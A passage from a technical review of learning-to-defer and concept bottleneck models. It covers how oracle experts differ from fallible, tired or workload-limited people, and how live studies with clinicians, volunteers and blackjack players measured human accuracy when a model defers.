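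Mou and colleagues built two selectors that take time into account. One has a separate deferral output for each time step. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome. They compared both with a standard selector trained on the same data without information about time.

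For their main experiment, Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 declining annotators. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, another had a temporary lapse and recovered, and the third changed more gradually. They turned each annotator's accuracy over 200 images into a curve of 50 steps and simulated an expert who followed that curve. They then repeated the test with the annotators' real answers. The system accuracies below are with the recurrent network as the time-aware selector.

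| Annotator | Simulated answers, standard selector | Simulated answers, time-aware selector | Real answers, standard selector | Real answers, time-aware selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.7% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Gradual change | 93.9% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% |

Allowing for time improved accuracy by similar amounts with simulated and real answers, although the third annotator's gain with real answers was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy itself varied more between the two tests. With real answers, it was two to three points lower for the first two annotators and more than one point higher for the third. The lower scores could be because people err more on difficult images, while the simulated experts err at random within each time step. With only 200 images per annotator, chance or the choice of images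 could also explain them.

The real-answer test is weaker evidence than it appears, because it uses the same 200 answers that produced the training curve. It shows that the selector can handle a real pattern of errors across images, but not that the annotator would follow the same curve in another session. Whether the curve repeats matters because most of the gain came from knowing it in advance. When the recurrent network received no feedback about the expert, its accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the curve, adding 0.58 points during a temporary 15-point drop in the first annotator's accuracy. But feedback comes only from deferred cases, so a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered.

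A second experiment used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. Mou and colleagues based the pattern of fatigue on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. They took the range of accuracy, 69.5% to 88.5%, from individual radiologists' results on the same chest X-ray collection. Within that range, they found the drift too small to change the deferral decisions over the week, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%.

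With the amplified drift, allowing for time raised the system's average AUROC from 0.792 to about 0.836 on one weekly pattern and from 0.774 to about 0.806 on another. AUROC is the probability that the system gives a patient with a condition a higher score than a patient without it. Mou and colleagues describe the amplified curves as a stress test, not an estimate of real performance. Their reason for amplifying suggests that assuming a steady expert may do little harm for a radiologist with ordinary levels of drift, provided the assumed accuracy is right.

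Accuracy can also drift upwards. In a third experiment, on 24,783 tweets, one simulated moderator started at 65% accuracy and improved with practice. The time-aware selector beat the standard one by 0.9 points with this moderator and by about 1.3 points with two others who became tired. Mou and colleagues chose all three accuracy curves to cross the classifier's own accuracy of about 88%, which guarantees room for a gain.

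### Limited time and unequal prices

An oracle can answer any number of cases. In the first X-ray example, where the system deferred 200 of 1,000 images, system accuracy is 0.96 if an oracle takes the radiologist's place. If the radiologist has time for only 120 of the deferred images, the model must answer the other 80. It would get 60% of them right if they were typical of the deferred images, so accuracy would drop to 0.928 even if the radiologist never made a mistake. The drop would be larger if the model had learned to rely on the expert for such cases.

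With several fallible experts, the limit also affects which expert should take which case. Suppose analysts A and B each have time for one more case. On the first case, A has a 0.95 probability of being right and B has 0.94. On the second, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. If each case goes in turn to the best available analyst, A takes the first and B the second, and the expected number of correct answers is 1.55, compared with 1.84 for the opposite assignment.

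DeCCaF, a workload method that Alves and colleagues proposed in 2024, first estimates each expert's chance of being right on each case, using past data with only one expert's answer per case. A solver then assigns the whole batch to maximize the expected number of correct answers within each expert's limit. In cost-sensitive tasks, the training gives more weight to the more serious errors.

DeCCaF was tested with teams of nine synthetic fraud analysts, in six scenarios that varied the number of alerts and the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. Misclassification costs were 8.4% lower on average. In five scenarios, DeCCaF was significantly better than a standard method for several experts. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of who would be right were no better than guesses. A team of oracles could have tested only the total workload limit,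 because the answers would have been the same however the cases were divided among them.

When people are absent, the effect is similar. In *FiFAR*, removing half the analysts from each batch raised the loss of the whole-batch method by around 2% when people handled half the cases, but made no clear difference when they handled a fifth.

A fixed penalty λ does not capture such limits, because the right penalty for one more deferral depends on how busy the expert already is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a language model that can pass queries to a queue for human experts. The system is penalized for each wrong answer from the model, each deferral, and each round a query spends waiting. The best rule is to defer when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the total penalty for adding one more query to the queue, including the delay it causes.

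Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for a deferral and 0.01 for each round of waiting, and the experts have a 50% chance of completing one query in each round. In the last round, after which no more queries arrive, the paper's formulas give a total penalty for deferring of 0.11 if the queue is empty and 0.31 if ten queries are waiting. The system should therefore defer when the model's chance of being right is below 0.89 with an empty queue, but only when it is below 0.69 with ten queries waiting. In earlier rounds the penalty for deferring can be higher, because an extra query may also delay later ones.

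The system doesn't know at the start how reliable the model is at each level of confidence. It learns this only from completed expert reviews, so the queue delays this information as well as the answers. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes low reliability until it has enough reviews, which makes it defer more at first. In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions, taking the queue into account brought no benefit when the experts finished each query before the next round, but was essential when they were slower. This work replaces the oracle's fixed price and unlimited time, but its experts still always give the correct answer.

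Different questions also take different amounts of time. A birdwatcher may need two seconds to see whether a wing is striped and several minutes to identify a difficult sparrow, and a radiologist can check for one bone spur faster than they can grade a whole knee. The DCBM loss adds the same penalty, λ, for each question. At λ = 0.1, three concept questions add 0.3 and one question about the species adds 0.1, so asking for the species gives the smaller penalty. If each concept question added only 0.02, the three together would add 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 for the species question.

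The loss could use a separate penalty for each variable, because it already sums a separate term for each one. With an oracle, lowering a concept's penalty from 0.1 to 0.02 would make the system defer that concept more often, at any confidence below 0.98 instead of 0.90. Even separate penalties would be a simplification, since a person who has opened a photograph to answer one question needs less time to answer the next one about it.

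### Errors in the labels

An oracle always gives the dataset's label, even when that label is wrong. If 5% of the labels on the deferred cases are wrong, the oracle still scores 100%, while a person who answers every case correctly scores 95%.

The comparison is even more misleading for a person who makes some mistakes. Suppose the task has two classes, the person and the labels are each right on 95% of the deferred cases, and their errors are unrelated. The person agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases. The person and the oracle are equally accurate, but the person scores 9.5 points lower on the test. Label errors may be especially common among deferred cases, because an image that is ambiguous for the model may also have been ambiguous for whoever labelled it.

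Wrong concept labels cause further damage during training. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by flipping each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability, and changing class labels at the same rate, in the bird dataset and a dataset of animals and their attributes. On the birds, task accuracy without interventions was 74.3% with the original labels, 50.3% with 20% noise and 4.0% with 40%. Noise in the concept labels alone caused nearly all of the drop.

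Correcting every concept at test time did not fully repair the damage. Park and colleagues found that accuracy still varied with the noise in the training labels, as follows.

| Concept labels flipped in training | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

The final predictor had learned the wrong weights from noisy data, so it could make mistakes even when given perfect concept answers. An oracle test can therefore reveal random errors in the training labels, as long as the test labels are clean. The table also suggests that moderate noise does little harm if somebody corrects all 112 concepts, but no birdwatcher would have time to correct that many.

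The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which lost more accuracy than average. With 20% noise, the model was right on 66% of these and 99% of the others. The vulnerable concepts also tended to matter most for the final answer. In 189 of the 200 species, they included all five of the most influential concepts. Correcting a few well-chosen concepts therefore helped considerably. At 20% noise, correcting five concepts in random order raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain ones raised it to 71.2%.

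Park and colleagues also entered wrong concept values to imitate an expert who makes mistakes. A few wrong values reduced performance only slightly in models trained on the original labels, but much more in models trained on noisy labels. A test with an oracle would not have shown this difference, because an oracle never enters a value that disagrees with the dataset.

Flipping labels at random is a crude model of human error. Real annotators are more likely to confuse particular colours or shapes consistently. If the training and test labels share such an error, the final predictor is trained on it and the oracle repeats it at test time, as with the majority-vote labels for black terns. Consistent errors are therefore harder to detect with an oracle than random ones, although they may be just as troublesome for a person using the system.

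### Where an oracle is enough

Despite these assumptions, an oracle takes less work to use than more realistic substitutes and is easier to reproduce. Two laboratories with the same model, selector and dataset will get the same result, apart from rounding. Simulating a tired radiologist requires choosing the shape of the curve, the range of accuracy and the degree of amplification, and each choice can change the outcome. A study with people is more realistic still, but nobody can repeat it exactly.

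An oracle isolates the model's errors, so researchers can use it to find faults in the model or selector before they involve people. If a hospital requires 98% accuracy and a system reaches only 96.5% with an oracle, no radiologist can bring that model and selector to 98% when measured against the same labels. The hospital can reject the system without recruiting anyone. A good result isn't enough to accept the system, because the test doesn't measure the radiologist's accuracy.

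Many researchers also repeat the test with less accurate experts, such as the 80% and 60% experts that Pugnana and colleagues used. When the model and selector are fixed and the expert errs at random on final answers, these extra tests add nothing to the shortfall formula given earlier. They are informative when researchers retrain the system for each expert, because the model and selector then change, and when the expert gives concept answers, as in the robot benchmark, because the formula does not cover them.

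A more useful sweep varies both the expert's overall accuracy and how much that accuracy differs between easy and hard cases. This sweep requires only arithmetic for the system that answers 70% of cases itself with 95% accuracy and defers the hard ones. The model alone is 91.0% accurate.

| Expert's overall accuracy | Equally accurate on all cases | 10 points worse on deferred cases than on kept cases | 20 points worse |
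|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (oracle) | 0.965 | not possible | not possible |
| 94% | 0.947 | 0.926 | 0.905 |
| 90% | 0.935 | 0.914 | 0.893 |
| 86% | 0.923 | 0.902 | 0.881 |

An expert who is right on 86% of all cases improves on the model if that accuracy is the same everywhere, but an expert who is right on 94% makes the system worse than the model alone if their accuracy drops by 20 points on hard cases. The oracle row has only one possible entry because an expert who is always right is equally accurate on all cases. To find which column applies to a real expert, evaluators need that person's answers on both the cases the model keeps and the cases it defers.

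## When real people answer

Researchers test deferring systems with two kinds of human answers. Recorded answers are the human labels described earlier, which people gave without the system. Live answers come from people who take part in the test and know something about what the model did, for instance that it declined to answer.

Recorded answers contain real human mistakes, including any that cluster on hard cases, so they avoid the main fault of an oracle. However, they show only what people do when no system is involved. Let $e_0$ be a person's accuracy on the deferred cases when working without the system, and $e_1$ the accuracy on the same cases when the system asks for help. A test with recorded answers measures $e_0$, but system accuracy in use depends on $e_1$, so the test overstates it by

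$$(1-c)(e_0-e_1)$$

where $c$ is coverage, as before. If being asked makes people more careful, the difference is negative and the test understates system accuracy. Only live answers can reveal $e_1$.

### Deferral tests with recorded answers

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on artificial data and on four real datasets with recorded human answers: CIFAR-10H images, tweets checked for hate speech, chest X-rays and photographs of galaxies. For the most accurate method on each dataset, they subtracted the model's accuracy on the deferred cases from human accuracy on the same cases. This difference is the expert's margin over the break-even accuracy. With an oracle, the margin would equal the model's error rate on those cases.

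On CIFAR-10H, people were 1.9 points more accurate than the model over the whole test set, but 26.5 points more accurate on the 10% of images that the selector ranked highest for deferral. The change in system accuracy is people's margin on the deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred. Deferring 10% of the images adds about 2.7 points, while deferring all of them adds only 1.9, because the model is slightly more accurate than people on the other 90%. The pattern is the same for the tweets, where deferring 10% adds about 3.0 points and deferring everything adds 1.9. An oracle test would not show this drop, because oracle accuracy never falls as the system defers more.

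On the galaxies, the model was more accurate than people's recorded answers whenever the system deferred more than about 30% of the photographs. When it deferred 20% and 10%, people were ahead by 6.8 and 9.6 points, but neither margin was statistically significant after a strict correction for the study's many comparisons. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferring would not improve on full automation, but the data are also compatible with a small gain.

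They also separated the X-rays by the patient's gender. When the system deferred 20% of cases, human readers were 26.2 points more accurate than the model on the deferred X-rays of men. The margin for women was smaller and not statistically significant, so they infer that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because women may still benefit by an amount too uncertain to confirm. The comparison is still useful, but it requires human answers, because an oracle makes no mistakes with either group and so cannot show whether a human expert serves one group worse.

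### Recorded answers about concepts

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) replaced the oracle concept expert's answers with human ones. They showed 89 crowd workers two bird photographs each from CUB and asked 28 questions about each photograph, covering features such as wing colour and bill shape. The workers selected every option they found plausible and dragged bars to show how probable each was. The researchers later entered the resulting 4,984 sets of probabilities into trained models as interventions.

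Some answers corrected a wrong species prediction, and others made a right one wrong. This happened even when the test used the correct species to choose the most helpful next question. Models trained on uncertain concept labels did better, but the problem remained. The models typically misclassified about half of the photographs, so the results describe difficult cases rather than the whole dataset.

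When a bird faces the camera, its back is hidden, so an honest person would give probabilities for the back's colour instead of the definite value an oracle supplies. Collins and colleagues point out that in such cases even the most expert person may not be an oracle.

On average, the workers gave probabilities that were too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones, and their most frequent answers were 0 and 100. Most workers appeared reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, but many easy zeros for rare options such as purple improved their scores. Some of the measured error may not be the workers' own, because the reference values were species averages, which can be wrong for an individual bird.

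The original CUB annotations record uncertainty more crudely. Annotators marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and researchers have to convert these marks into numbers to use them. Collins and colleagues found that changing the number assigned to "probably" sometimes changed task accuracy dramatically. Researchers also have to decide how to divide the remaining probability among the other answers. An annotator who marks a dagger-shaped bill as "probably" may be hesitating between two similar shapes or among all of them, and assuming the latter made interventions much less useful. The simulated concept expert in the DCBM experiments on CUB also drew on this recorded uncertainty, so its error rate depended partly on how researchers chose to convert the marks into numbers.

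These workers all answered without seeing a model's predictions. Someone correcting a concept bottleneck model sees its predicted value first, and might accept it or look more closely because of it.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, first tuned a deferring system on recorded answers and then gave the deferred cases to people. The system decides whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. On the tuning data, individual volunteers matched the consensus label on 96.1% of photographs, and the model matched it on 97.2%. An oracle selector would have reached 99.4%, or 99.9% if the volunteers' errors had been independent of the model's.

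The researchers set the system to defer about 1% of photographs. It deferred 1,297 of the roughly 150,000 in the test set. The model would have been right on 57.7% of these, and it was right on 97.8% of those it kept.

In the live experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred photographs. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. They randomly varied whether the participant saw a message about the deferral, the model's prediction, both or neither. Participants' accuracy is given below, and the approximate figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.

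| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The deferral message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not collect response times, which might have confirmed this.

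Showing the prediction lowered accuracy because wrong predictions misled people more than right ones helped them. When people were not told about the deferral, seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs that the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. If these effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help only if the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. A selector that works well defers cases that the model often gets wrong, so showing the prediction on those cases tends to lower accuracy.

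People also struggled with the same photographs as the model. When they did not see the prediction, they were right on about two thirds of the photographs that the model had classified correctly and only about half of the rest, which is no better than guessing. Most of the gap between 96.1% accuracy in the recorded data and about 60% in the experiment therefore has causes other than people being asked to answer. The deferred photographs were much harder, the sample included more of the model's errors than usual, and the participants were different people.

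The wording of the message hardly affects this system's overall accuracy because the system defers only about 1% of photographs. A change of 3.5 points in human accuracy moves system accuracy by less than 0.04 points. In a system that defers half its cases, the same change would move it by 1.75 points. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, but the effects of the messages differed slightly between them.

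### Deferring part of a patient's case

A later experiment produced a less favourable result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each needs its own treatment. The model made a separate prediction for each cause, so it could defer one and answer the other two, much as a DCBM can defer one concept.

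Each clinician treated nine patients described in an online survey. The first three came without any predictions. For the other six, a random half of the clinicians saw every prediction. The other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions the researchers had chosen to withhold. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative and that they should judge for themselves.

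The table shows results for the decisions the model got wrong, plus a few it got right but for which the researchers still withheld the prediction. A false negative is a patient who needed a treatment and did not get it.

| | No model | Prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

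Withholding the predictions eliminated the additional unnecessary treatments but not the additional missed treatments. A test with recorded answers would have counted the deferred decisions as 62% accurate, but clinicians got only 55% right. That difference could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. The increase also matters more than the accuracy figure shows, because Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one, while the zero-one deferral loss weights both errors equally.

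Clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other causes. If so, a DCBM could create the same problem whenever it shows a person some concept values and asks about the rest. In an exploratory comparison, the false negative rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the two groups also differed in age, gender and profession.

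Some of the apparent effect of being asked could reflect tiredness or fading interest later in the survey, because every clinician treated the three patients without predictions first. A third group that continued without the model would have settled this. Only the comparison between the two groups that used the model was randomized, and their false negative rates were almost the same.

The experiment also used an unrealistically good selector. Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total withheld. The break-even accuracy on the deferred decisions was therefore about 11%, which any clinician could beat. A selector that could be used in practice would withhold many more correct predictions, and a clinician with 55% accuracy might then make the system worse than the model alone.

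The two experiments had opposite results, so no standard correction can turn $e_0$ into $e_1$. In the Serengeti experiment, the system deferred the whole question and the message helped. In the hospital cases, the clinicians saw part of the model's output and missed more treatments. The participants, tasks and designs also differed, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

### Clinicians and card players who could intervene

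Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, replaced the oracle concept expert with people. In their first study, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each judged ten skin images of either melanoma or a benign growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. They saw the model's diagnosis and its values for 22 clinical concepts. They could change any value with a slider, and the model then recomputed its diagnosis. Half of them also saw saliency maps, which highlight the image areas behind each concept prediction. The clinicians then gave their own diagnosis.

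Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 interventions across 32 of the 120 judgements. The concept values mostly became more accurate or stayed about as accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 interventions changed the diagnosis.

The clinicians who intervened were right in 78.6% of their own diagnoses (55 of 70), compared with 78.0% (39 of 50) for those who did not (p = 0.46). One more mistake by the first group would have reversed the order. Given the variation between clinicians, the true difference could be about 11 points in either direction, so the study cannot show whether interventions help, harm or make no difference to a clinician's accuracy.

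The comparison would be hard to interpret even with more participants, because the clinicians decided for themselves whether to intervene. Those who did may have been more curious, less confident or more sceptical of the model. They also seem to have intervened more often when they disagreed with it. Clinicians' answers matched the model's initial diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they used a slider and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret this as evidence that interventions help people trust the model appropriately, but doubt about the diagnosis could equally have caused the interventions.

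People also seem to have used the sliders to experiment, which an oracle never does. Furby and colleagues counted an intervention as an error correction if the clinician changed a concept once and set it close to 0 or 1. By this definition, 48 of the 93 interventions were corrections and the other 45 were adjustments, many of them probably made to see how the model would react. The definition is imperfect, since a clinician who is 80% sure that a concept is present might sincerely set it to 0.8. But if half the interventions were not meant as corrections, the model's accuracy after them is a poor measure of how well clinicians can correct it.

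In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack each. A model suggested moves in all but the first game. One version chose the best move on 98.9% of test hands, and the other, which the researchers had deliberately weakened, chose it on 81.3%. The concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them, making 243 interventions.

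These interventions raised the weaker model's accuracy or left it unchanged. They lowered the stronger model's accuracy, which is unsurprising because it had few errors to correct and 73 of the 84 interventions on it were adjustments. The following rates show how often the players' own moves were right.

| Model and display | Players who intervened | Players who could have but did not |
|---|---|---|
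| Stronger, concepts only | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Stronger, with saliency maps | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Weaker, concepts only | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Weaker, with saliency maps | 86.6% | 83.5% |

The third row shows the clearest difference, but it too compares players who chose to intervene with players who did not. Across all players with sliders, the advantage of those who intervened was not significant (p = 0.195). Showing the concept values without sliders was associated with higher accuracy than showing only the suggested move. Accuracy was 91.0% against 84.6% for the stronger model and 81.4% against 78.1% for the weaker one (p = 0.042 for both models together).

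Several figures in the paper need correcting before anyone relies on them:

- The overall accuracy for players who intervened appears as 83.3%, which is lower than in all four of their subgroups and therefore impossible. The figure for players who did not intervene is 84.7%, so the two were probably swapped. The published version of *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions* contains the same figures.
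- The text gives the two blackjack models' task accuracy as 99.8% and 96.4%, but these are their concept accuracies. The mistake makes the weaker model look much better than it was.
- The text states that clinicians without saliency maps reversed 17.6% of their interventions. They reversed 6 of 82, or about 7%. The higher figure is 6 of the 34 adjustments.
- The reported rise of almost 13 points in agreement between clinicians and the model after interventions comes from the method of counting. The later figure includes agreement with any diagnosis the model gave along the way, so it cannot be lower than the initial figure. Agreement with the model's final diagnosis was 65.6%, exactly as it was at the start.

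The studies test the assumption behind the oracle concept expert, but not deferral. No selector chose which concepts to ask about, nothing limited the number of answers, and the person gave the final answer in every case. In a live test of a DCBM, the system would choose the questions, and its recomputed answer would be final unless it also deferred the final answer to the person.

A useful additional test would replace the same concepts on the same images with the dataset's labels. Shin and colleagues had found that true concept values increased the error of some models on this collection of skin images. If the labels also failed to improve the diagnoses here, the problem would be the model rather than the clinicians.

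### Teams and their better member

The blackjack results also show that a person working with a model can do worse than the model alone. Players chose the best move 74.4% of the time in the first game, which had no suggestions, and most groups did better with suggestions. Some of that gain may have come from practice. The stronger model was right on 98.9% of test hands, but no group using it scored above 91.0%. Those players would have done better to accept every suggestion. With the weaker model, most groups scored slightly above the model's 81.3%, and so also above players on their own, although the model's figure comes from a separate set of hands.

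The clinicians' overall accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 70% for the model on the same ten images. This does not show that the team outperformed its better member, because no clinicians worked without the model, and they might have scored 78% or more on their own.

A deferring system protects against the main failure in the blackjack study only on the cases the model keeps, where nobody can override it. In the Serengeti system, the model was right on 57.7% of all deferred photographs, while people scored between about 56.5% and 61.9% on a sample that was harder for the model. People would probably score somewhat higher on the full set, but their margin over the break-even accuracy is small enough that the wording of the message matters.

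### Estimating the effect from live data

Once a system is in use, evaluators can estimate the effect of deferral from its records. Palomba and colleagues define it by two possible outcomes for each case. Let $T(1)$ equal 1 if the human answer would be right and 0 otherwise, and let $T(0)$ do the same for the model's answer. The effect of deferring the case is

$$\tau = T(1)-T(0)$$

which is 1 if the expert corrects an error, −1 if the expert spoils a right answer, and 0 if the choice makes no difference. As mentioned earlier, what an evaluator can recover depends on which answers the records contain. The table adds the situation in research datasets, which may have human answers for every case.

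| Answers available | What an evaluator can estimate |
|---|---|
| Human and model answers for every case | The effect of deferring any case, and so the accuracy of any selector |
| Human answers for deferred cases, model answers for all | The effect on the deferred cases, and what deferring fewer of them would do |
| Human answers for deferred cases, model answers for kept cases | The effect for cases at the threshold only |

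The second row usually applies to a company that runs its own model, since it can easily compute the model's answers to deferred cases. The third row may apply to an outside auditor if the company will not release those answers.

Suppose a system defers every case with a score of 0.6 or more. Just above that score, the experts are right on 85% of cases, and just below it, the model is right on 78%. If the cases are otherwise alike, deferring raises accuracy by 7 points at the threshold, so the system should defer slightly more. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that neither the experts' nor the model's expected accuracy jumps at exactly that score. Evaluators can find evidence against this assumption but cannot prove it.

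In the artificial data, the estimate correctly showed where the threshold should be. It was −35.6 points when the system deferred 80% of cases and +48.5 points when it deferred 40%. System accuracy was highest between those settings. On the real datasets, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Few cases lie near any one threshold, so the method needs far more data than a comparison over all deferred cases.

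These methods compare the expert's answers with the model's. In live data, the expert's answers already include any effect of being asked. That helps when the alternative to deferral is the model alone, but it is a problem for a hospital that wants to compare a deferring system with doctors who read every case themselves. Palomba and colleagues treat the effect in this second comparison as the first with its sign reversed, which is correct only if doctors answer a deferred case as they would in ordinary work. Jabbour and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do.

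To measure the difference, a hospital could mix a random sample of the deferred cases into the doctors' ordinary work without mentioning the model. Comparing the doctors' answers on these cases with their answers on the other deferred cases would give $e_0-e_1$ directly. The hospital could also send doctors a small random sample of the cases the model keeps, to check whether they are less accurate on the cases it defers. If the system kept 9,000 cases and doctors read 2% of them, the 180 answers would be enough to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 4 or 5 points.
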